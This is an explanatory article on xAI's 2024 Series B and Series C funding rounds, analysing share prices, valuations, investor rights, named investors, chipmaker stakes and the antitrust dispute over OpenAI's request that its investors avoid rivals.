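# xAI's Series B and Series C funding rounds of 2024

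## xAI before the 2024 rounds and the rights its preferred shares carried

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok. In 2024 it sold shares to private investors in two large rounds. It announced the first, the Series B, in May and the second, the Series C, in December, and put the size of each at $6 billion. Later audited accounts give $7.0 billion for the Series B, so the two rounds together come to about $13.0 billion. Those accounts became public because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then set out to list its own shares on the stock market. The registration statement that SpaceX filed in 2026 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, lists the price, number and rights of every class of xAI preferred share.

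X.AI Corp. dates to March 9, 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal. Musk announced the company that July and released Grok in November (Fortune, 2024). Grok was still xAI's only product in December, when *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) described the company's close dependence on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. xAI had trained Grok on data from X, and X offered access to Grok through a subscription that started at $16 a month.

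xAI needed outside money because its rivals had far more of it. Microsoft had put some $13 billion into OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and whose board he left in 2018. xAI had raised well under a tenth of that by the end of 2023. The bills ahead were for building models and for one of the world's largest supercomputer clusters, according to ChainCatcher's *Musk offers 25% stake in xAI to investors* (2024), which relayed a Financial Times report.

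### The terms of a funding round

Startups usually sell shares in rounds and give each round a letter. A company's fully diluted share count is the number of shares that would exist if every preferred share, option and similar right became common stock. For example, a hypothetical company with 80 common shares, whose employees hold options to acquire 20 more, has a fully diluted share count of 100.

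An investor now agrees to buy 25 new shares at $4 each. That price values the existing 100 shares at $400, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the investor's $100 gives a post-money valuation of $500, and the investor owns 25 of 125 shares, or 20%.

Investors in such rounds nearly always take preferred shares. If the company is sold or winds up, holders of preferred shares are paid before holders of common shares. They can also exchange their preferred shares for common stock. If a buyer paid $150 for the invented company, the investor would collect 20%, or $30, with common shares, but with preferred shares would first get back the full $100, leaving $50 for everyone else. The $4 is the original issue price, and the $100 is the investor's liquidation preference.

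Dividing a company's valuation before a funding round by the round's share price gives its share count, which private companies seldom publish. Musk wrote on X that xAI was valued at $18 billion before the Series B investment. The Series B price was $11.97 per share, so xAI had roughly 1,504 million fully diluted shares at that point.

### The Series A and X's stake

xAI's first outside money came from the Series A. On December 5, 2023 the company filed a Form D, the short notice that a US company sends the SEC after selling shares privately. xAI was seeking $1 billion and had sold nearly $135 million, Wagner reported. A CNBC item, *Elon Musk’s AI startup — X.AI — files to raise $1 billion*, added that four investors had bought so far and that the first sale took place on November 29. xAI did not name them. It did declare a "binding and enforceable agreement" for the rest of the shares, and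 The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* inferred from this that xAI might already have the whole amount.

The inference looks right. SpaceX's accounts record the sale of 750 million preferred shares for $750 million during 2023, which matches the number of Series A shares that holders other than X owned. A footnote puts the total Series A issue at 1 billion shares and attributes the difference to X, which therefore held 250 million. At $1.00 a share, the whole class comes to $1 billion, the amount on the Form D.

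It is less clear how much of that billion was cash, because the accounts treat X and xAI as a single group and cancel out dealings between them, including whatever X gave for its shares. The valuation firm Mercer Capital (2025) wrote that X obtained its stake by providing access to its data. If so, the Series A brought xAI about $750 million in cash.

In November 2023 Musk wrote that investors in X would own 25% of xAI, a claim that circulated widely in 2024. A year later the Financial Times reported that these investors, who had backed the $44 billion purchase of Twitter, had received a quarter of xAI's equity "across both fundraising rounds", and that new shares had not diluted them. Teslarati reported that Musk had given them the stake. The Deep Dive was more doubtful. Its article *Is Elon Musk Rewarding Loyalty or Selling Opportunity with xAI Stakes?* quoted the market commentator Keubiko,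 who believed X investors had received only an opportunity to invest.

The accounts fit Keubiko's reading better. X's 250 million shares were about 17% of the 1,504 million shares that existed before the Series B. They were a quarter of the Series A, which may be where the 25% came from. The Series B cut X's portion to about 12%, which matches Mercer Capital's figure for the diluted stake. Musk was X's majority shareholder, so the other Twitter backers indirectly owned less than half of that 12%.

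The backers could still have reached 25% by buying shares. Musk's team gave investors in X and SpaceX first refusal on the Series B, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024). A quarter of the company after that round would have been about 522 million shares. Even if all of X's 250 million shares count toward that total, the backers would have had to buy another 272 million for about $3.3 billion. That is possible in a $7.0 billion round, but they would have paid for those shares rather than received them as a gift.

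In early 2025, when banks were trying to sell debt left over from the Twitter purchase, people with knowledge of the matter valued X's stake in xAI at about $6 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *X debt shopped along with $6bn sweetener from Elon Musk’s AI bet*. At the Series C price of $21.65, 250 million shares would be worth $5.4 billion, close enough to suggest that this was the same block. By then, the investment firm Fidelity had cut its valuation of all of X to $9.4 billion.

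### Dividends, conversion and votes

Note 13 of SpaceX's accounts describes the rights of xAI's Series B and Series C shares. The yearly dividend was $0.60 per Series B share and $1.08 per Series C share, 5% of the issue price for each. xAI owed it only if the board declared it, and skipped dividends did not accumulate. Paying both classes in full would have cost about $650 million a year, but xAI had declared no dividends by the end of 2025. xAI could not pay common shareholders a dividend until it had paid the preferred one. Preferred holders would then have shared in any further dividend as though they had already converted to common shares.

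Holders could convert their preferred shares into common stock at any time. Forge Global, a marketplace for private company shares, lists the ratio as one for one on its *xAI IPO* page. Note 13 defines the ratio as the issue price divided by a "conversion price", which changes if xAI splits its stock or makes certain dilutive share issues. If a later sale at a lower price reduced the Series C conversion price from $21.65 to $20.00, each Series C share would convert into about 1.08 common shares, which would offset part of the holder's loss.

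Each Series A share had ten votes, while each Series B or C share had one. Series A shares were also cheaper, so a dollar invested in the Series A bought about 120 times as many votes as a dollar invested in the Series B. At the end of 2024, the Series A had 10 billion votes, counting X's shares, and the Series B and C together had 862 million. The Series B and C investors had put in $13.0 billion and held about 8% of the preferred votes.

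This could have affected more than the election of directors. All the preferred shares would convert automatically, losing their liquidation preference, if xAI went public in an offering that met the charter's criteria or if holders of a set percentage of the preferred votes agreed in writing. Note 13 does not give the percentage and mentions no separate vote for each series, so on its face the Series A holders might have been able to end the later investors' liquidation preference. Large investors usually negotiate protection against this, and the charter may well contain a safeguard that the summary in the accounts leaves out.

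### What each class would receive in a sale

If someone bought xAI, each preferred holder would receive either the original issue price plus any declared but unpaid dividends or what the holder would get by converting to common stock just before the sale, whichever was greater.

At the end of 2024 the preferences came to $1.0 billion for the Series A, $7.0 billion for the Series B and $6.0 billion for the Series C, or $14.0 billion in all. The table shows how three sale prices would divide among the classes, after xAI had paid its debts. It takes the $50 billion valuation that Forge Global gives for the Series C, which at $21.65 a share implies about 2,309 million shares. Some 447 million of those would be common shares and options. (Musk's $18 billion figure implies about 504 million. Both valuations are round numbers.)

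| Sale price | Series A | Series B | Series C | Common shares and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.3 billion | nothing |
| $40 billion | $16.7 billion | $9.8 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $43.3 billion | $25.3 billion | $12.0 billion | $19.4 billion |

A $10 billion sale would not cover the preferences, so each preferred class would recover about 71 cents on the dollar and common holders, including employees, would get nothing. At $40 billion, Series C holders would take back their $21.65 a share, while the other preferred holders would convert to common shares worth about $16.73 each. At $100 billion, every preferred holder would convert, because a common share would be worth about $43, twice the Series C price. Converting becomes the better choice for Series B holders at a sale price of about $30 billion and for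 Series C holders at about $50 billion. The preferences therefore protected investors against a steep fall in xAI's value without reducing what common shareholders received if the company did well.

The $10 billion row assumes that the three classes rank equally, based on Forge Global's summary of the charter, which lists every series as first in the order of payment. Note 13 gives a ranking for SpaceX's own preferred shares but none for xAI's. If the newest class had ranked first, the Series C would have recovered its full $6.0 billion, the Series B would have received the remaining $4.0 billion, and the Series A and common holders would have received nothing. Forge Global's share counts are out of date. It lists 501 million Series B shares, while the auditors accepted 584.9 million, and its Series A entries add up to the $135 million in the first Form D. The ranking may still be correct,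 but the audited accounts don't confirm it.

Note 13 describes the charter that xAI adopted on March 28, 2025, when it merged with X. Holders of the 2024 shares exchanged them one for one for shares of the same series in the new parent company, and later amendments made no economic changes to the existing series. The prices and share counts in the note therefore also apply to the 2024 shares. The voting and other rights probably do too, but the 2024 charter may have differed.

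### The end of benefit-corporation status

xAI was still a Nevada benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose, when the Series A investors bought in. Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* first reported this status. According to The Decoder, xAI's purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The status committed xAI to weighing the interests of employees and others it dealt with. Nevada law also required it to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

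xAI gave up this status in May 2024, the month in which it announced the Series B. It made no announcement at the time, and the change came to light in 2025, when CNBC reported on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed the findings and noted that Musk was in litigation with OpenAI when xAI made the change. xAI became an ordinary for-profit corporation, and its duties to assess and report on its public impact lapsed. Benefit-corporation status governs how directors weigh competing interests and has no direct effect on dividends or liquidation preferences, so the financial terms of the new shares did not turn on it.

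## The Series B of May 2024

Talks over xAI's second round began in 2023 and were still going on in late May 2024. Over that time, the reported target rose from $1 billion to as much as $6.5 billion, according to *Elon Musk's xAI nears close of deal valuing the artificial intelligence start-up*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. Musk publicly denied the early reports.

### From $1 billion to $6 billion

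In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that xAI had secured $500 million towards a $1 billion goal and was discussing a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion. Musk called the report "fake news" without saying what was wrong with it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI startup xAI raises $6 billion*. The $500 million figure was probably wrong, because xAI had already sold $750 million of Series A shares to holders other than X by the end of 2023, according to SpaceX's accounts. Those shares cost $1.00 each, which valued the whole company at about $1.5 billion at most, so the reported valuation must have been for a new sale.

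Within a week the Financial Times, citing three sources, reported that xAI wanted up to $6 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. According to The Decoder's summary, the targets were sovereign wealth funds in the Middle East, family offices in Hong Kong, and investors in Japan and South Korea, with Morgan Stanley coordinating. Musk replied on X that "xAI is not raising capital" and that he had spoken to nobody about it, The Irish Times reported. This was one of several such denials, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's xAI gets $6B in new funding and announces valuation*.

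Four months later xAI announced a round of exactly that size. The second half of Musk's denial could have been true if other people held the talks, but the first half is harder to defend, because Bloomberg's source dated the start of the deal to 2023 and the investment firm Brookfield had prepared a pitch deck for xAI late that year. Axios' *Elon's AI venture being sold as part of a "Muskonomy"* (2024) described the deck, which presented xAI as a way into all of Musk's ventures. According to the deck, X would supply a constant stream of new posts to train on, the carmaker Tesla would supply video, and the brain-implant company Neuralink would help with "strong alignment to human safety".

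By early April, reports gave a lower figure. *Elon Musk’s friends are reportedly looking to help raise $3 billion* (Ma, 2024) relayed one of them, and Bloomberg put the talks at $3 billion to $4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Said to Close In on $6 Billion Fundraising* (2024). On the weekend of April 20, Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, was still offering investors a $3 billion round that valued xAI at $15 billion before the new money. Within days the terms had changed to $6 billion at an $18 billion valuation. RetailWire's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Rival xAI Is Raising $6 Billion in Funding* (2024) attributed the change to the number of investors who wanted to take part. TechCrunch reported the new terms that week, citing a source close to the deal.

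Kate Clark, a columnist at The Information, wrote that the deal would close on a Friday, apparently May 10, but it didn't. On May 23, Bloomberg reported that the final close would come in June and that xAI was now seeking as much as $6.5 billion (*Musk's xAI Nears Close of Deal Valuing Startup at $24 Billion*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). On the evening of Sunday, May 26, xAI announced a $6 billion Series B on its website.

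### The investors

The announcement named seven investors, "amongst others". They included Valor Equity Partners, an American investment firm whose founder belongs to Musk's inner circle, and Vy Capital, an investment firm based in Dubai. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital are large Silicon Valley venture capital firms, and Fidelity Management & Research manages Fidelity's mutual funds. The other two were Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi billionaire, and Kingdom Holding, the investment company he chairs. Kingdom Holding trades on the Saudi stock exchange, and in 2022 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund bought a $1.05 billion stake in it, according to Zawya.

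All the investors xAI named had also backed Musk's purchase of Twitter. The Irish Times reported this for most of them, and *Fidelity cuts value of X stake, implying 73% decline in former Twitter* (Diaz, 2024) does so for Fidelity. As that title suggests, the Twitter investment had gone badly by the time xAI sought money. The named investors had therefore already lost a good deal on paper with Musk and were willing to back him again. The January reports of sovereign funds and Asian family offices had suggested a wider search. Some of those investors may be among the "others", but the only Middle Eastern investors named were already Musk's partners.

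Two of the seven named investors, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI. In January, Fortune (2024) had argued that Musk's options among American venture capital firms would be limited because so many had already invested in OpenAI, the company xAI was built to compete with. It listed Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz along with Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital and K2 Global. xAI did not name the last three as investors, so their stakes in OpenAI may have kept them out.

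xAI did not say how much each investor put in. Kingdom Holding is the only one of the seven to have disclosed its amount, and it did so months later, when it bought into the Series C. It told the Saudi exchange that its Series B investment had been the same size, $400 million, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*. At $11.97 a share that would have bought about 33 million shares.

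xAI's list of investors left out Ron Baron, a fund manager and early backer of Tesla. Bloomberg, in a story carried by Gulf News, cited a person familiar with the deal as saying that Baron had set up a partnership called BaronxAI that was putting $130 million into the May sale. TechCrunch also named Gigafund and Future Ventures, two venture firms run by friends of Musk, as participants. The Kingdom Holding and Baron investments total $530 million, less than a tenth of the round. Who supplied the rest, and in what portions, is unknown.

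### Who could get in

Existing backers of X and SpaceX had first refusal. Bloomberg reported in January that X shareholders would be allowed to buy a stake in xAI worth at least 25% of what they had invested in X.

This rule is another possible origin of the claim that X investors would own 25% of xAI, and it too would give them a right to buy shares, not free shares. Kingdom Holding's investment is compatible with the rule. Zawya values Kingdom's X stake at $1.89 billion at the time of the takeover, a quarter of which is about $470 million, and Kingdom invested $400 million. But Kingdom is only one investor, and the rule may have changed before May, since Bloomberg's sources expected the final terms to take a few more weeks.

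The Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, cited one anonymous participant in the round who said that investors who had raised questions about Musk's other ventures were unable to get in. The claim rests on that one source, but Clark at The Information described similar pressure on investors. Venture capitalists, she wrote, felt they could not turn xAI down without risking their place in Musk's next company. Some also hoped that backing xAI would get them a larger stake in SpaceX. If these accounts are right, the $18 billion valuation partly reflected what investors thought of Musk's other companies, so it is a less reliable guide to what they thought of Grok.

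Smaller investors often came in through special purpose vehicles, which are funds set up to hold shares in one company. The fund's manager gets an allocation and sells portions of it to clients. Axios found signs of this in SEC filings, although none of the investors it contacted replied to confirm their involvement. Gulf News gives typical charges of 1% to 2% a year plus as much as 20% of profits, while Baron's funds charged about 1% a year and locked up clients' money for about eight years. If a $100 investment doubled over eight years, with annual fees charged on the original sum, a manager charging the top rates would take about $36 of the $100 gain, and Baron about $8.

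### Price and valuation

After the announcement, Musk gave xAI's pre-money valuation as $18 billion, as Fortune's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024) reported. Adding the announced $6 billion gives a post-money valuation of $24 billion, so the new investors would own a quarter of the company. Some headlines used $18 billion and others used $24 billion for the same deal.

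The table compares the terms Birchall first offered in April with the announced round and the amount in SpaceX's audited accounts. The price in the first row is an estimate that assumes xAI had the same 1,504 million fully diluted shares in April as the final terms imply.

| | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Price per share | New shares | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
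| First April terms | $3 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion | about $9.98 | 301 million | 16.7% |
| As announced in May | $6 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion | $11.97 | 501 million | 25% |
| As audited | $7.0 billion | $18 billion | $25.0 billion | $11.97 | 585 million | 28% |

The change in April therefore raised the price by a fifth, or about $2 a share, within days. Investors who had been ready to pay the lower price got a worse deal, but evidently enough of them stayed. Existing shareholders got more for each share xAI issued, but they still ended up with a smaller percentage of the company than under the first terms, because xAI sold many more shares.

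The price was also about 12 times what Series A investors had paid, starting only six months earlier. xAI had announced two improved versions of Grok's underlying model since then, but most of the increase probably reflects the Series A's low price. Bloomberg had reported talk of a $15 billion to $20 billion valuation as early as January. The French AI company Mistral, also about a year old, was about to raise €500 million at a valuation of €5 billion, according to The Irish Times. xAI's pre-money valuation was more than three times that.

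### The extra billion

The announced amount was either too low or soon out of date. SpaceX's accounts list 584.9 million Series B shares with a total issue value of $7,001 million, about 84 million shares and $1.0 billion more than the announcement implied.

According to the group's accounts, its preferred share issues in 2024 totaled $13,001 million, the sum of the Series B and Series C, so xAI issued the extra shares before the end of that year. It also seems to have sold them for cash. The group's companies received $13,101 million from selling stock in 2024, enough to cover both rounds, and the cash flow statement shows no new borrowing in 2023 or 2024 that xAI could have converted into Series B shares. The money did not come from X or SpaceX, because a footnote identifies the classes of xAI preferred stock they held, and the Series B is not among them.

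No public source names the buyers or gives the date of the sale. A Form D would normally help, since a company has to file one within 15 days of its first sale, but no Form D for the Series B is publicly known. The SEC's index lists xAI's *Form D* (2024), filed on December 5, 2024, but that filing came more than six months after the Series B and relates to the Series C.

The most likely explanation is that xAI announced the round before it had finished selling shares. Bloomberg's source had said three days earlier that xAI would spend the next few weeks trying to get closer to $6.5 billion. In the announcement, xAI gave the size of the round but did not say that it had closed, and the Associated Press wrote that investors "will put up" the money. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for private company shares, dates the Series B to June 28 on its *xAI Stock* page, which would fit a final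 close that month. The page gives the amount as $6 billion, but this is weak evidence against a larger total because the page also lists the Series A at only $135 million, the sum in xAI's first filing.

The $7.0 billion figure is well above even the $6.5 billion target. Either demand in June was stronger than xAI expected, or the company sold more Series B shares at the same price later in the year. If it sold them in the autumn, the buyers would have got a low price, since xAI was then preparing to sell its next class of shares for $21.65.

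When Kingdom Holding Company (2024) announced its second investment in December 2024, it put xAI's Series B valuation at $25 billion, not $24 billion. This was not a typo, because the company also calculated an 80% increase from that figure to $45 billion. The $25 billion matches the larger amount raised, since it equals Musk's $18 billion pre-money valuation plus $7.0 billion. This suggests that at least one large shareholder knew by December that the round had grown. However, Kingdom Holding did not explain its figure and could have rounded up from $24.5 billion, the valuation that a $6.5 billion round would have produced.

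The additional sale made little difference to what investors who had bought in May owned. Without it, Kingdom Holding's $400 million would have been 1.67% of a company worth $24 billion. With it, the stake was 1.60% of a company worth $25 billion, which had another $1.0 billion in cash.

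## The Series C of December 2024

By late October 2024, five months after announcing the Series B, xAI was in talks with investors again. The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks in *Elon Musk's xAI in talks to raise funding* (Jin, 2024), which said the company hoped to raise several billion dollars at a pre-money valuation of about $40 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Seeks $40 Billion Valuation in New Funding Round* (2024) also reported a $40 billion valuation and said the talks were at an early stage and could end without a deal.

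xAI's reported valuation rose in November. On November 15, CNBC reported that xAI was raising up to $6 billion at a $50 billion valuation and expected to close early the next week. Sovereign funds in the Middle East would supply $5 billion and other investors $1 billion, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk’s xAI raising up to $6 billion* (2024), which reposted the CNBC story. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that day that the Financial Times's sources said xAI had already raised $5 billion in the same deal and was worth $45 billion. *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $5 Billion and Doubles Valuation*, from PYMNTS, cites a November 20 Wall Street Journal report that xAI had raised $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation.

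xAI filed its Form D on December 5. The filing reported $6 billion from 97 investors, an average of about $62 million each, with stakes as small as $77,593, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024). It gave no valuation and did not name the investors. If xAI met the 15-day filing deadline, it sold its first Series C shares no earlier than November 20. That fits CNBC's account of a deal about to close.

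On December 23, xAI (2024) announced the round on its website and named 14 of the investors. It said the round had closed, which it had not said of the Series B in May. SpaceX's audited accounts support this, since they list the Series C at $6.0 billion, the amount xAI announced.

### Was xAI worth $45 billion or $50 billion?

Both figures are roughly right, but only one includes the new money. The accounts list 277.1 million Series C shares at $21.65 each. The smallest investment in the Form D, $77,593, gives limited support for that price because it is within a dollar of the cost of 3,584 shares.

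xAI had about 1,504 million fully diluted shares before the Series B and sold another 585 million in it, which makes 2,089 million. At $21.65 each, those shares were worth $45.2 billion, the pre-money valuation. Adding $6.0 billion gives a post-money valuation of $51.2 billion, and the new shares made up 11.7% of the company.

The $50 billion valuation reported in the press probably dates from when xAI had raised only $5 billion, since $45.2 billion plus $5 billion is $50.2 billion. The last $1 billion would then have raised the total to about $51 billion without the press updating its figure.

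Kingdom Holding Company gave xAI's current valuation as $45 billion when it announced its Series C purchase on December 25, but did not say whether that included the new money. Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024) reports that the company's statement to the Saudi exchange put the valuation at 168.75 billion riyals, which is the same $45 billion converted at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar. The table compares each reading with the share price.

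| Reading | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Shares before the Series C | Change since the Series B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the accounts | $45.2 billion | $51.2 billion | 2,089 million | none (assumed) |
| $45 billion is pre-money | $45.0 billion | $51.0 billion | 2,079 million | down about 10 million |
| $50 billion is post-money | $44.0 billion | $50.0 billion | 2,032 million | down about 60 million |
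| $45 billion is post-money | $39.0 billion | $45.0 billion | 1,801 million | down about 290 million |

Rounding easily explains the small differences in the second and third rows. For the last row to be right, about 290 million shares would have to have disappeared between the two rounds. They could not have been preferred shares, because the accounts still list all of the Series A and Series B shares at the end of 2024. So more than half of xAI's common shares and options would have had to disappear, and there is no sign of a buyback or cancellation on that scale. Kingdom Holding's $45 billion must therefore be the pre-money figure.

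These calculations assume that xAI issued few other shares between the rounds and that the company was worth $18 billion before the Series B, a round figure from Musk. If xAI had also set aside 50 million shares for employee options, both valuations would be about $1.1 billion higher. Neither assumption is likely to be wrong by enough to make the last row plausible.

The confusion lasted. In June 2025 The Irish Times (2025) still described the deal as a $5 billion round at a $45 billion valuation.

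The distinction matters most when calculating an earlier investor's gain. The Wall Street Journal's comparison of $50 billion with $24 billion in the spring overstates that gain, because part of the increase was cash from the new investors. Kingdom Holding's 80% gain, from $25 billion to $45 billion, is the better measure because it compares the company's value just after one round with its value just before the next. The share price rose by a similar 81%, from $11.97 to $21.65.

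Kingdom Holding paid for its second $400 million purchase from its own resources, Argaam reported. It received 18.5 million shares, compared with about 33 million for the same amount in the Series B. Its total stake, 2.2% of xAI, had cost $800 million and was worth about $1.12 billion at the Series C price of $21.65 a share. The gain was only on paper, since nobody had offered to buy the shares back at that price.

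The final price was also higher than the one under discussion in October, when a pre-money valuation of $40 billion implied about $19.15 a share. The price rose 13% in a few weeks and, as in the spring, investors who had entered the talks early paid more as a result. xAI's existing shareholders gave up less than 12% of the company for $6.0 billion, much better terms than in the Series B, when they gave up 28% for $7.0 billion.

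### Old and new investors

Six of the investors that xAI named in December were also on its Series B list: Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, Kingdom Holding, Sequoia Capital, Valor Equity Partners and Vy Capital. The seventh investor on the May list, Kingdom Holding's chairman Prince Alwaleed, was not named individually in December.

Eight of the investors had not been named before. Three were BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager; Lightspeed, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm; and Morgan Stanley, the bank that had reportedly coordinated xAI's search for money in January. Another three were state-linked Gulf funds: MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and the Oman Investment Authority (OIA). xAI called the last two, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, "strategic investors", meaning that they also had a business relationship with the company.

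According to Teslarati, the Financial Times had reported in November that only investors who had backed xAI in earlier rounds could take part. Teslarati's examples include Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. Both are better known for backing Musk's purchase of Twitter, so the rule may have covered investors in either xAI or Twitter.

Even that looser version fits the December list badly. QIA qualifies, because its subsidiary Qatar Holding committed $375 million to the Twitter purchase in 2022. As a shareholder in X, it would already have owned a little of xAI indirectly. Musk's May 2022 SEC filing on the purchase listed none of the other seven newcomers as equity partners. MGX could not have been listed, because Abu Dhabi only set it up in 2024. Morgan Stanley did back the purchase, but as a lender.

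Some of the eight could have bought xAI shares earlier without publicity, since xAI never published a full list of its Series B investors, but there is no evidence that any of them did. It seems more likely that the rule had exceptions, or that it applied only to the first $5 billion, which was the size of the round when the Financial Times described it.

Earlier investors had a reason to want priority, because an investor avoids dilution by buying the same percentage of the new shares as it holds of the old ones. The Deep Dive relayed a claim that X's investors kept an undiluted 25% of xAI. If that is true, they would have had to buy a quarter of the Series C, for about $1.5 billion. The returning investors might have bought that much between them, but Kingdom Holding's $400 million is the only individual amount on record.

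CNBC's report that Middle Eastern sovereign funds would put in $5 billion is also hard to confirm. The three Gulf funds on the final list could have afforded it. But according to Verdict, when the Wall Street Journal later described the deal as a $5 billion round, it named QIA, Valor, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz as participants, and only QIA is a sovereign fund.

### Chipmakers as shareholders

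Nvidia was already xAI's main supplier when it became a shareholder. Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and xAI reportedly wanted the Series C money to buy 100,000 more.

Critics of such deals object that the chipmaker helps pay for its own sales. Suppose Nvidia bought $250 million of Series C shares and xAI spent the money on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each at the time, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia would get its cash back and report $250 million in sales. In effect, it would have swapped 10,000 chips for 11.5 million xAI shares. Investors who treated those sales as evidence of demand for AI chips would be counting an order that Nvidia had financed itself. If xAI then failed, Nvidia would have given up the chips for worthless shares.

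Nvidia answered this criticism in general terms in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts. It denied relying on vendor financing, in which a seller funds its customers' purchases, and argued that its investments were small relative to its revenue. The memo was not about the Series C, and AMD has not offered a comparable defense of its own investment in the round.

How well the defense works here depends mainly on whether xAI would have bought the chips anyway, and it probably would have. It had built Colossus before Nvidia's investment became public, and it had far more money from other sources. Neither chipmaker disclosed the size of its stake, but CNBC's November report allows a rough upper limit. If sovereign funds supplied $5 billion of the $6.0 billion and Kingdom Holding another $400 million, at most $600 million was left for everyone else. That would have paid for 24,000 chips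 at the list price, less than a quarter of the planned order, and Nvidia and AMD had to share it with BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia and dozens of others. (CNBC was describing a plan, so the limit is only as good as its sources.)

AMD's position was different because xAI described Colossus as an all-Nvidia machine, down to the networking equipment. AMD therefore had no order of comparable size that would return its investment as revenue. It may have been hoping to win xAI as a customer, which is an ordinary reason for a supplier to invest.

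The objection became stronger in 2025. That October, people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that xAI was raising $20 billion, with Nvidia among the backers. The financing included a special purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025). This linked investment to orders much more directly than the Series C, in which xAI received cash that it could have spent on salaries or electricity. Nvidia also invested in xAI's Series E of January 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

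### OpenAI's request to investors

xAI was raising the Series C just after its largest rival had asked investors to stay away from it. On October 2, 2024 OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round. Within a day Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had wanted its investors to refrain from funding five competitors. They were xAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses.

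Clark's *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* gave a similar account, citing two people with direct knowledge of the request. She thought it reasonable for a startup to ask its backers not to fund its greatest competitors. She wrote that this had once been the norm, but that investors had increasingly been backing several AI companies to hedge. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) reported that the request was not legally binding.

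Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. On November 14, a day before CNBC reported that xAI was about to raise up to $6 billion, he added xAI as a plaintiff. Musk and xAI then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply until the trial. Among other things, it would stop OpenAI and Microsoft from making or enforcing agreements not to invest in competitors. Musk and xAI argued that the two companies had organized a boycott of xAI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

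The plaintiffs offered little evidence. xAI submitted three newspaper articles about the request, and its chief financial officer later declared that one venture capital investor had refused to invest in xAI because of it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disregarded the declaration because xAI filed it too late, and added that it would not have changed the result. xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

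OpenAI replied with a sworn statement from its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the claim false and denied telling anyone that they could invest in OpenAI only if they gave up investing in its rivals. He said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on March 4, 2025. She found no direct evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to boycott xAI, and was not persuaded that xAI had suffered irreparable harm. OpenAI had pointed out that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, and xAI had not denied it. The total was in fact higher, since the two 2024 rounds alone brought in $13.0 billion. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, and the judge took no position on what OpenAI had told its investors.

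The Series C list does not settle that question either. Nvidia, Fidelity and MGX invested in OpenAI's October round, according to S&P Global (2024), and all three appeared on xAI's list less than three months later. That counts against a strict ban, but it is compatible with a request that investors could ignore. It is also compatible with Altman's version if the three held their xAI shares passively or had no special access to OpenAI's information. Other investors in OpenAI's round, including Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, are absent from xAI's list, but they may never have wanted to invest in xAI. xAI got its $6.0 billion at a higher price than it had been discussing in October, though the round might have been bigger or more expensive without the request.

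Gonzalez Rogers then said she would stay the antitrust claims while the dispute over OpenAI's founding promises moved ahead quickly, according to MLex's *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed*. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of that trial. Only two of the original 26 claims went before the jury, which unanimously found in May 2026 that Musk had brought them too late. The jury did not consider the alleged boycott, which the court had left for a possible second phase.

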